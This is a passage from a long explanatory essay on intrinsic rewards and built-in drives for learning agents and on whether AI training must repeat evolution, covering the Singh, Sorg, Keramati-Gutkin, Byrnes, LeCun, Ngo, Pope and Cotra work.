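The creature is hungry nearly all the time, so the first column matters most. There, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the creature is also thirsty, although thirst never counts towards fitness. Every candidate reward that did better than the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, and fitness peaked at this 0.04 penalty.

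With this penalty, a drink reduces the creature's total penalty by about 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so it can learn that water is good before it has ever eaten. If only meals are rewarded, it can't learn this until it has drunk by chance, reached the food before its thirst returns, and eaten. If the food is ten steps from the water, it gets there before becoming thirsty again only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

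A much larger penalty would cause a different problem. If the penalty for thirst were 0.4 per step, a creature that walked ten steps back from the food while thirsty would lose 4, more than it could expect to gain by eating, so it would do better to stay by the water. Singh and colleagues found rewards that kept creatures free of thirst far more of the time, but those creatures didn't eat often enough.

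Water is useful in every one of these worlds, so the search can build its value into the reward function. Each creature still has to learn where the water is, because that changes from life to life.

In another experiment, the food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the creature ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the creature's 20,000 steps. The best reward penalized hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Creatures with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play, which also has no immediate benefit.

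These experiments show clearly that a limited learner can gain more fitness by pursuing something other than fitness. They are weaker evidence about how evolution finds such rewards, because the experimenters decided that the reward should depend on hunger, thirst or the state of the boxes, and the search only had to find the right reward values.

Trying every possible reward function also soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible situations, and if each situation can have one of ten rewards, there are 10^1,024 possible reward functions. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes this problem and describes later methods that improve a reward function gradually.

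### Why extra rewards help limited learners

A creature that fully understood its world would drink because it knew it couldn't eat without drinking, so it wouldn't need to dislike thirst. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent with perfect understanding would do best by caring only about its expected number of descendants. An agent that lacks this understanding benefits from valuing food and sex directly.

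Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how limited the learner was. Their agent lives in three dead-end corridors and looks for a worm at the end of one of them. When it eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The agent plans d steps ahead, and it never needs to look more than eight steps ahead to find a route to the worm. Sorg and colleagues gave it an extra reward proportional to

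1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The extra reward is 0 for repeating an action immediately and 0.9 for an action it last took ten steps ago, so it encourages the agent to try neglected options.

The extra reward made no difference when d was 0, because the agent didn't plan at all, or when d was 8 or more, because the agent could already find the best route. For values in between it helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

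In a second experiment, the agent could plan any distance ahead but could see the worm only when it was on the same square. It also couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | Less than 0.01 |
| Acting at random | 6 |
| Rewarded for eating and for neglected actions | 75 |
| Able to keep track of where the worm could be | 115 |

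The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. It kept predicting worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. In the best mix of rewards, the reward for trying neglected actions had nearly seven times the weight of the reward for eating. Rewarding neglected actions made up for much of the agent's poor memory, but an agent with a suitable memory did better still.

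Drives like this can also help in more than one world. Sorg and colleagues tested another agent in a world with a dark room in the middle, where it couldn't tell the squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept going into the room and ate 14 worms per 1,000 steps. When it was also penalized for visiting places where its predictions kept failing, it took the long way around the room and ate 90. Adding the same penalty raised its score from 34 to 78 in a different world, where a powerful fan blew it away from the worm. The best possible score there was about 83.

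Sorg and colleagues conjecture that extra rewards matter less as agents become more capable, and don't matter at all for an agent without limits. Every real AI system has limits, so the case for built-in drives depends on which limits a system has and whether removing them is easier than compensating for them.

### Rewards for returning to a set point

The hungry-thirsty creature is either thirsty or not, but animals get thirstier over time and stop drinking when they have had enough. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a reward that behaves this way. They treat the body as a list of quantities, such as energy, water and temperature, each with an ideal value or set point. The animal's drive measures how far the body is from all of these set points:

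D(H) = (Σ_i |h_i* − h_i|^n)^(1/m)

Here h_i is the present level of quantity i, h_i* is its set point, and n and m control how quickly the drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the body from H to H + K, its reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

For example, when n is 4, m is 2 and only energy is off its set point, the drive is the square of the energy shortfall. The table gives the reward for a meal that adds 2 units of energy.

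| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units too low | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 units too low | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 unit too low | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the set point | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one. If the animal in the first row is also 6 units short of water, the meal's reward falls from 20 to about 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin point out that real animals' needs interfere with one another in this way, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

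They also prove that if later rewards count for less, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. Suppose an animal that is 6 units short of energy can eat its fill now, for a reward of 36. If it instead lets its shortfall grow to 8, for a punishment of 28, and then eats its fill for a reward of 64, the total is still 36. But if each later step counts for only 0.9 times as much, waiting brings −28 + 57.6 = 29.6, so the animal should eat now.

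An animal with this reward can also learn to prevent problems, which a simple thermostat can't do. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, they learned to warm themselves when they noticed the signal. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same.

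In another simulation, an agent began 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time, at first without knowing which direction was better. It never went more than 40 units away in a million steps, because every step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment. An animal can therefore learn to avoid a fatal state without ever reaching it, but only if the danger builds up gradually. An animal one step from the edge of a cliff has a normal internal state, so it needs a different warning, such as a fear of heights.

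Naoto Yoshida and his colleagues have applied these ideas to artificial agents. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports their finding that a simple reward for capturing food doesn't produce homeostatic behaviour, presumably because it gives the agent no reason to stop eating. In other work, Yoshida treated homeostasis as a survival problem and had agents maximise their chance of surviving several steps ahead. In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), his team trained larger neural networks and compared several homeostatic rewards. A reward based on how much the drive fell, like Keramati and Gutkin's, worked best, and the agents changed their behaviour according to the state of their simulated bodies.

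Man and colleagues object that many earlier "homeostatic" systems only kept some arbitrary number within a range, and that nothing happened to the system if it failed. In their image classifier, the digits 5 to 9 can raise the classifier's own learning rate and the digits 0 to 4 can lower it. At regular intervals, the classifier tests recent images with and without the learning-rate change from its predicted digit, and keeps whichever rate gives more correct answers. This let it keep up when the correct labels changed quickly. But the classifier has no set point, and its "need" amounts to getting its ordinary task right, so the result is weak evidence for adding a separate drive.

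Homeostatic rewards are useful for a robot that has to look after itself, but neither line of work tested whether they help an agent learn a wide range of unrelated tasks.

### Byrnes's two-part brain

Steven Byrnes has given the most detailed account of how simple drives could guide a mind with a much more complex understanding of the world. In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. He thinks it starts life with no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate circuits that trigger reflexes and determine what is rewarding.

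The steering subsystem can detect low blood sugar or something scuttling across the skin, but it can't understand a mortgage or a bakery. Yet a person can look forward to the bakery and dread a letter about the mortgage, so innate rewards must somehow become attached to learned ideas. Byrnes proposes that thought assessors do this. These are parts of the learning subsystem that each learn to predict one of the steering subsystem's reactions, such as salivating, flinching or releasing a stress hormone. The process goes roughly like this:

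1. The cortex produces a thought, such as walking to the bakery.
2. The thought assessors predict which innate reactions would follow, based on what happened after similar thoughts.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, such as how hungry the person is, and gives the thought an overall value.
4. If the value is high, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is low, the brain drops the thought and tries another.
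5. When the person eats a bun or gets wet in the rain, the steering subsystem's actual reaction corrects the thought assessors.

Suppose the assessors predict an 80% chance of something sweet and a 30% chance of getting cold and wet. If the person is hungry, the steering subsystem might assign a value of 5 to the sweet food and −4 to getting cold and wet, so the walk is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.8. After a large lunch, the sweet food might be worth only 1, and the value of the walk falls to −0.4. The person now stays at home, even though the assessors' predictions haven't changed.

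This is a plausible way for a few innate reactions to influence complicated plans, but the division between the two subsystems is controversial. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke argue that babies begin with some understanding of objects, numbers and other people, which is hard to reconcile with a cortex that starts from nothing.

Byrnes separates drives that general intelligence requires, such as curiosity, from human drives that an AI could do without, such as compassion or a fear of heights. Designers could also add drives that no animal has, such as a desire to increase a company's bank balance. His theory therefore supports a fairly modest version of the claim about capability, in which a brain-like AI needs some innate reward function and probably some form of curiosity.

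### Marblestone and LeCun on what AI research has neglected

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, builds on Byrnes's account. In a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025, he argued that AI researchers have paid a lot of attention to architectures and learning algorithms but have neglected reward functions and other objectives. They tend to prefer objectives that are easy to write down, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may instead have built many specific objectives for different parts of the brain and different stages of life. Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording had already proposed this view of the brain in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016).

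He argues that the genome, though small, could hold many short rules about what to reward. For example, an innate circuit might react to something that looks or moves like a spider. A learned predictor can then extend this reaction to the words "there's a spider on your back", which no gene could have specified.

He also cites surveys of the mouse brain that found many more cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex. We would expect this if the cortex repeats a general-purpose learning circuit while each innate rule needs its own wiring. But these older regions also control breathing, sleep and body temperature, so not all of the variety is related to rewards.

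The larger problem is that mice have these regions too. If complicated reward functions were enough for general intelligence, many mammals should have it. A few unusual human drives could have made the difference, such as a child's urge to imitate adults and share attention with them. That would fit the cultural account of human evolution, in which accurate copying lets knowledge build up. Nobody has shown which innate circuits produce these urges, so for now the argument supports experimenting with AI objectives but doesn't specify which ones to use.

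Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put built-in drives at the centre of a proposed machine in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its cost module measures how uncomfortable the machine is in a situation s:

C(s) = Σ_i u_i IC_i(s) + Σ_j v_j TC_j(s)

The terms IC_i are intrinsic costs, which designers hard-wire and the machine can't change by learning. They might include damage, low power or a lack of anything new to learn. The terms TC_j belong to a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The weights u_i and v_j can change with the task. The machine uses a learned model of the world to predict each plan's outcome, then chooses the plan with the lowest total cost.

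For example, a cleaning robot's intrinsic cost might rise only when its battery falls below 10%. At 40%, it has not yet risen. But if the robot's critic has learned that cleaning two more rooms usually leaves the robot stranded, it will predict a high intrinsic cost for that plan, and the robot will recharge first. The intrinsic cost is much like hunger, and the critic's prediction is like an animal's learned expectation of hunger.

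LeCun expects the machine to get most of its knowledge by observing the world and predicting what happens next, rather than from these drives, because rewards carry too little information to teach it so much. The intrinsic costs determine what it does with that knowledge.

The 2022 paper proposes a design but reports no experiments. Meta later tested part of it with V-JEPA 2 (2025), a model that learned mostly from video and could then plan a robot arm's movements. It chose movements by minimizing the difference between the predicted result and a picture of the goal. People supplied the goal for each task, so the experiment supports planning with a learned world model but doesn't test built-in drives.

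### What a stronger learner still needs

The hungry-thirsty creature needed a penalty for thirst because it had to discover the value of water by trial and error. A language model could read the rules, infer that it has to drink before it can eat, and go to the water first without needing to dislike thirst. People have written down many such connections between actions and distant results, which they discovered partly because they were thirsty, afraid or curious. A model that learns from this writing can benefit from those drives without having them.

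This is the strongest reply to Marblestone and Byrnes, and some evidence supports it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct final answers and the right format. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches, although nothing rewarded these habits directly. DeepSeek also tried rewarding good intermediate steps, which would play the same role as the thirst penalty, but found that the benefit didn't justify the extra computing.

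DeepMind's XLand agents, by contrast, started without human knowledge, and the early generations needed a temporary reward to get them to move objects around. Extra rewards helped an agent that rarely reached its goal but added little for a model that already knew enough to succeed some of the time, which is roughly what Sorg and colleagues' conjecture predicts.

Supporters of built-in drives can answer that, even with human text to learn from, a model working on a problem nobody has explored may never reach a solution that training could reward. Curiosity could help, if only as an extra reward for trying approaches that differ from earlier ones. A robot that has to work alone for months might benefit from a penalty for low power or damage, even if it could in principle work out why these matter. A simple warning may take less computing time than planning from first principles and be more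 reliable.

The optimal reward is defined relative to the learner A as well as the worlds in P, which also counts against copying the human list of drives. Human drives suit a creature with a human memory and lifespan and one fragile body. An AI with exact records and many copies has different weaknesses, so the rewards that help it most would probably be different too. It might gain nothing from a sweet tooth or a fear of spiders, but a great deal from a dislike of situations where its predictions keep failing.

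## Whether training has to repeat what evolution did

An AI that needs different rewards from an animal may also not need an animal's evolutionary history. How much of that history a designer has to copy depends on two disputes common to all four views. Researchers disagree about how many environments would lead a learner to general intelligence. If most rich environments would, the details of human evolution don't matter much. Researchers also disagree about whether training is like evolution or like one person's childhood. If it is like evolution, it has to supply the pressures that built the brain. If it is more like childhood, programmers have already done evolution's part, well or badly, before training starts.

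### Easy paths and hard paths

When Ngo set out the easy-paths and hard-paths hypotheses in 2020, he pointed out two reasons an environment might not produce general intelligence. General intelligence may bring little advantage there, or it may bring a large advantage but never develop, because gradient descent takes small steps and each one has to improve the score.

Suppose that in some environment a general learner would score 95, a collection of narrow tricks would score 80, and every mixture of the two would score about 70. Training that finds the tricks will stay with them. The hard-paths hypothesis says that most environments, including complicated ones made of many separate tasks, fail in one of these ways. The easy-paths hypothesis says that in many environments general intelligence is far better than the alternatives, and small improvements lead all the way to it.

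Ngo's main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers once expected that a program would need something close to general intelligence to play chess well, and later had similar hopes for Go and the strategy game StarCraft. Programs mastered all three and were useless for anything else. Ngo thinks this happened because training rewards a learner only for how well it does on its training tasks, not for ability at tasks it has never seen. Engineers can discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely, which helps with new examples of the same task. Nobody knows how far that helps with the much bigger jump people made when they did mathematics with brains that had evolved for other things.

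Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which every animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, without adding weight or using more energy, and their brains evolve for 100 million years while their bodies stay the same. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should become able to work out scientific laws. Ngo expects that most wouldn't. Some animals live alone and have little use for language. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so successfully that they wouldn't benefit from more intelligence.

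This is an intuition about an experiment nobody can run, and it depends largely on the bodies being fixed. A dolphin can't light a fire no matter how many neurons it has, but a designer can give a simulated agent any body. Ngo answers that simulations have a similar problem, because even the best video games don't let players take objects apart and recombine them freely.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

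We can't tell how hard it is to produce general intelligence from the fact that humans evolved it in a world nobody designed for the purpose. We would observe the same thing however hard it was. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares a case where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard it is lives on a planet where it evolved.

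Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created, in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand are created, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows the setup finds that she is in room 7.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from the people who exist. Her chance of being in one of the first ten rooms is 100% after heads and 1% after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If she also accepts the self-indication assumption, her existence is evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. This cancels the evidence for heads from her room, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

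The self-indication assumption, when applied to planets, favours the view that intelligence is easy to evolve by a factor of about 10^1000, enough to outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to learning so much about biology from so little data. The same assumption implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, so we have to look at other species.

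### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Observers are bound to find that their own ancestors took every step that intelligence requires. They aren't guaranteed to find clever animals on distant branches of the family tree, so those animals are better evidence.

Getting from a simple nervous system to the intelligence of an octopus, crow or elephant doesn't seem to take extraordinary luck, since separate lineages have done it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are comparable to apes on several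 tests.

The rest of the way is less certain. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three explanations that fit these animals equally well:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.
- The step from a chimpanzee or a crow to a human is very hard.
- The wormlike ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

Eyes show how the last of these could happen. They evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that can't be scaled up, as a chess program does. The lack of a second human-level species is also weak evidence, because the first one may prevent others from evolving. Humans have wiped out many species and already occupy the niche of the dominant tool user.

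Shulman and Bostrom get some further evidence from timing. They call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed before time T runs out, the share that succeed by an earlier time t is therefore

(t/T)^n

Human intelligence appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, with perhaps 1.1 billion years left in which it could have evolved. If evolving intelligence takes 7 hard (very unlikely) steps, roughly 21% of the planets that succeed would do so this early. If it takes 20, only about 1% would. This counts against intelligence having required a long series of lucky accidents. The same model suggests that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated.

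This offers an AI designer only limited reassurance. If large groups, cooked meat, skilled hands and the other conditions on Ngo's list all had to coincide, the coincidence could count as a single hard step. A change that takes 100 million years on average doesn't count as hard, but it would be much too slow for a company to wait for in a simulation.

### What GPT-3 changed

GPT-3 moved Ngo towards the easy-paths view. It had done the same for Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI alignment research, and he now expected general intelligence sooner. Both had doubts about how capable a model could become by training on text alone. Ngo thought that models trained on language might stop improving before they developed real reasoning.

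In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo described a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that a model that has to memorise more and more patterns from the real world needs to understand them at a higher level, so it gradually builds a picture of the world. He admitted that he had come to this view only after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky accepted the continuous range but doubted that models built exactly like GPT-3 could reach human depth by learning more and more patterns, since people reach it with fewer.

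Ngo expected AI to surpass people at programming and proving theorems while still falling short of general intelligence. Yudkowsky was also comfortable with the idea that an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before any AI could end the world. So Claude's proof in November 2026 doesn't settle which of them was right.

Language models show that one environment, human text followed by checkable tasks, can lead very far toward general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence about how many other environments could do the same. Text is an unusual environment because generally intelligent people wrote it. Agents that trained without it, such as the hide-and-seek players and the walkers in POET, remained specialists. The hard-paths hypothesis could therefore be true of environments in general without hindering a company, which needs only one path that works. The hypothesis would matter again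 if progress from text and checkable tasks stalled, because designers would then have to find another environment with little idea of where to look.

Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that environments would become a serious bottleneck, because posing a problem takes less effort than solving it. Later experiments support only part of this. The problem-setting model that Bailey and colleagues trained easily invented hard theorems, but the solver learned nothing useful from them. Problems that make the learner better at other tasks are harder to find, and reaching general intelligence requires them.

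### Evolution or childhood

The table gives two ways of matching the human case to the training of a model.

| In humans | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers writing and testing code |
| The genome | The trained weights | The code, before any training |
| Learning during life | What the model picks up within one task or conversation | Training |
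| An adult's knowledge and habits | What the model has picked up by the end of the task | The trained model |

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes defends comparing training to learning within a lifetime. He doesn't expect engineers to set up a blind search and wait for it to design an intelligent machine they don't understand. People developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, then building something and improving it, rather than by breeding generations of machines. Similarly, people invented the learning algorithms that AI uses, then ran them to produce trained models.

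Byrnes expects this to continue because automated search is best at designing things that are quick to run and very complicated. A program that recognises photographs is both, since a computer can run it thousands of times a second and no engineer could write down every detail of what a truck looks like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may rest on a few simple principles, but testing it properly can take weeks on a large cluster of computers. If each test takes two weeks, a search through a million candidates would keep one cluster busy for about 38,000 years.

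If Byrnes is right, training doesn't have to repeat the evolutionary process that made the brain a good learner. Engineers need to find a good learning algorithm and give it a suitable reward. The training environment then serves the same purpose as a childhood among people who already have language and schools.

GPT-3 already posed a difficulty for this view. It could often continue the pattern when given a few examples of a new task. This ability came from training without anyone designing it, much as animals' ability to learn came from evolution. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in a sense but thinks it is the wrong sort of learning. A person who resolves a contradiction can build on the result for years, and answering even a single hard question may require learning something partway through. He doubts that a model with fixed weights can learn in this way.

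Models with fixed weights have since advanced far beyond GPT-3, writing proofs that build on thousands of intermediate results. Byrnes's point about lasting learning has held up better, since companies are still trying to make models that remember what they learn at work. Training a language model therefore resembles both a childhood, because it stores facts, and evolution, because it shapes how the model learns from what comes next. Yudkowsky similarly puts training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

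### Learning that dies with the learner

Human abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very quickly, so some people expect AI to make a similar leap. Pope (2023) objects to this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Pope thinks the human leap happened because of a peculiar flaw in evolution that AI training doesn't have.

What an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection changes genes only very slowly. Culture lets humans pass on some of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to the next generation, cultural change is still about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

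These figures are very rough. A brain update and a generation of selection are different kinds of unit, and a generation draws on the births and deaths of a whole population. But the gap is so large that the argument holds even if the figures are far off.

Companies use nearly all their computing to train the model itself and keep what it learns, rather than deleting it and passing only a slight change to the next model's starting point. This leaves no discarded learning for a new method to recover. Pope adds that humans became capable of so many things because science and culture widened what each generation could learn from, not because of a small change in the brain. A designer who accepts this would focus more on widening the training data than on recreating the conditions in which the brain evolved.

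Ngo made a related argument in the 2021 debate. He doubts that humans gained a fundamentally new way of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two lineages split so recently. He thinks the main difference is that chimpanzees evolved without a cumulative culture, whereas AI systems have one from the start of training. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised among people don't learn algebra.

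Today's models also share evolution's flaw of losing what individuals learn to a greater extent than Pope's account suggests. A model may learn a great deal during a week's work and lose most of it when the work ends. If companies find a reliable way to combine what millions of copies learn, progress could speed up for much the same reason that human progress did. Pope accepts that AI systems could bring rapid progress by improving AI research or actively looking for new training data, though he expects a smaller jump than the human one.

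### Slow checks on fast learners

A designer who skips evolution may still need another way to correct a system that is learning the wrong thing. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a fast loop inside a slow one. The fast loop learns efficiently but may learn the wrong thing, and the slow loop, though wasteful, can correct it because it responds to outcomes that really matter, such as whether an animal dies or a company goes bankrupt.

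A company would learn little about how to run its business from bankruptcy alone. It makes millions of decisions, and whether it eventually goes bankrupt doesn't show which of them were mistakes, such as hiring the wrong accountant or choosing the wrong city. Managers therefore follow quicker measures, such as the number of daily users. If those measures are misleading, the company can do well on them for years and still fail.

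DeepMind used both loops to train agents for a team game of capture the flag. Each agent learned from points for events within the game, which were frequent enough to guide its learning. But an agent could collect points while its team lost, so DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents and replaced those that lost too often with slightly altered copies of better ones. The alterations also changed how much each event was worth to the agent, so the slow loop adjusted the rewards used in the fast loop.

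Gwern extends this to pain. Engineers once made gloves and socks that warned people who couldn't feel pain about dangerous heat or pressure, but the wearers ignored the warnings. When the engineers added electric shocks, some wearers switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Gwern concludes that pain has to be unpleasant and hard to turn off, because otherwise people would override it whenever their plans seemed more important. This plausibly explains why pain is so hard to ignore, but pain fits the scheme less well than death does, because it acts within one life and doesn't select among individuals.

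For AI, the argument supports a check that the learner can't alter, though the check needn't be fatal. A proof checker can provide one in mathematics. For a model that runs a business or advises patients, the outcome that matters may arrive years later, so companies rely on quicker measures and have to watch for differences between those measures and the eventual outcome. Selection among released models can help, but there are few releases a year to learn from. One advantage it has over selection among companies is that software can be copied exactly. Gwern points out that companies can't reproduce accurately, so a successful one rarely passes on whatever made it succeed.

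### Evolving a network that learns quickly

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested what a slow loop adds to a fast one. They ran this cycle for thousands of generations:

1. Start with a population of networks and train each one briefly on a task.
2. Score the networks after this training, and choose the best as parents.
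3. Go back to each parent's weights from before the training, add small random changes, and use the result as a child.

Children inherit nothing that their parents learned. Selection can only favour starting weights from which a network learns well.

One task was to match things with their attributes, such as a canary with the ability to fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were still no good at it without further training. But with training, they reached the target in 148 passes through the data, while a network with random starting weights needed 1,597.

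With 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes for each network, the search that produced this speed used about 40 million passes. It saved 1,449 passes for each network later trained from the result, so the savings would match the passes used in the search only after somebody had trained about 28,000 networks. Such a search is worthwhile in evolution because billions of animals use what it finds, and it could be worthwhile for an AI company if the result was useful for enough different purposes.

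Midler and Vazquez haven't shown that it would be. The networks evolved and trained on the same task, so they may have become good at learning only that task. One reviewer asked for a test in which networks evolve on many tasks and then learn a new one, and for a comparison with short bursts of ordinary training without selection. Another argued that researchers had already published essentially the same method. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks kept the pole up for an average of 5 time steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained ones. Midler and Vazquez report no test of whether the evolved networks could learn to balance it faster.

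Pope expects this sort of double loop to use computing power inefficiently. He cites a well-known method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in its inner loop, and a later study that got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that loop.

### Machines that discover learning rules

Other researchers have searched for the learning rule itself, which tests Byrnes's claim more directly. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) had a program build rules from simple mathematical operations and kept the ones that trained agents best. Starting from nothing, the program rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton had helped invent decades earlier that learns from the difference between successive predictions. When it started from an existing algorithm, it found variants that also worked on games it hadn't used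 in the search.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) took a similar approach, with a neural network as the learning rule. Many agents, each in its own environment, learned by the same rule for a whole lifetime. The outer loop then changed the rule to make agents more successful over their lifetimes.

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, no search of this kind had produced a state-of-the-art learning algorithm, but one has since done so. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that used the combined experience of many agents to find a learning rule that beat every existing one on a standard set of Atari video games. The rule has agents make predictions that no person specified. Some of these turned out to be about upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would be later.

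According to notes on the paper by davidlxu (2026), the rule also worked on sets of games not used in the search, including NetHack, a difficult adventure game. A version found using a larger and more varied set of environments did even better. A rich environment may therefore both give an agent more to learn and improve the way all agents learn.

The result contradicts Byrnes's strongest evidence, but much of his view still stands. People still chose the agents' networks, the general form of the rule and the method that adjusted it. The discovered rule trains agents to play video games, but nobody has shown that it would help a learner with the range of tasks people can do.

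Language models have made design and search harder to distinguish. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found new learning methods for games with hidden information. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, then keeps the versions that do well in tests. This process has variation and selection, like evolution, but its variations come from a model trained on human engineering knowledge, so it can skip most of the useless changes that random mutation would try.

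### What it would cost to run evolution again

If every shortcut failed, a company could in principle simulate evolution. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing that would take. Her evolution anchor is the total amount of computation in all animal brains since the first neurons:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 operations per second = 10^41 operations

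The first number is roughly the time since neurons appeared, rounded down. The second comes from assuming that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10,000 operations a second. A computer performing 10^21 operations a second would need about three trillion years to do this much computation.

Shulman and Bostrom's earlier estimate assumed 10^25 neurons alive at any one time, about a tenth of them in insects. Their total for the whole of evolution is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

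Cotra's figure could be much too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that it includes the computation for animals' neurons but not for their environment. An animal can't learn to find water unless the simulation includes water. One reply was that an extra 4 × 10^24 operations a second would hardly change the total, yet would provide a good graphics card's worth of computing for every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface. That might be enough for large animals, but it leaves only a few thousand operations a second for each worm's surroundings. Whether Cotra's figure is much too low therefore depends on how much detail small creatures' surroundings need.

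Luck could matter even more. If evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one suitable planet in a million, the expected number of operations rises from 10^41 to 10^47. Lin's *Biological anchors external review* raises a more basic problem. Evolution searched among possible genomes, some of which we know build intelligent brains. Nobody knows how to define a set of computer architectures that is certain to include a suitable one and is small enough to search. Without such a set, 10^41 operations might not be enough even in theory.

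There are equally good reasons to think the figure is too high. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as contests between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been fatal also kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that engineers could avoid this waste, but that the size of the saving is unknown and could be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

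Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked the total in another way, by estimating how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support at the efficiency of a human brain or body. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 operations, slightly below Cotra's estimate. The check doesn't answer Sempere, because a simulator would need a great deal of computation to reproduce the rivers and weather that evolution didn't have to compute.

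Energy would be a problem too. In Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield guessed that simulating and testing one human-like network would take 0.1 exajoules. He multiplied this by a million to allow for populations, generations, other species and failed attempts, which gave a total of about 200 years of the world's energy use. The factor of a million is also a guess, and he called it very optimistic.

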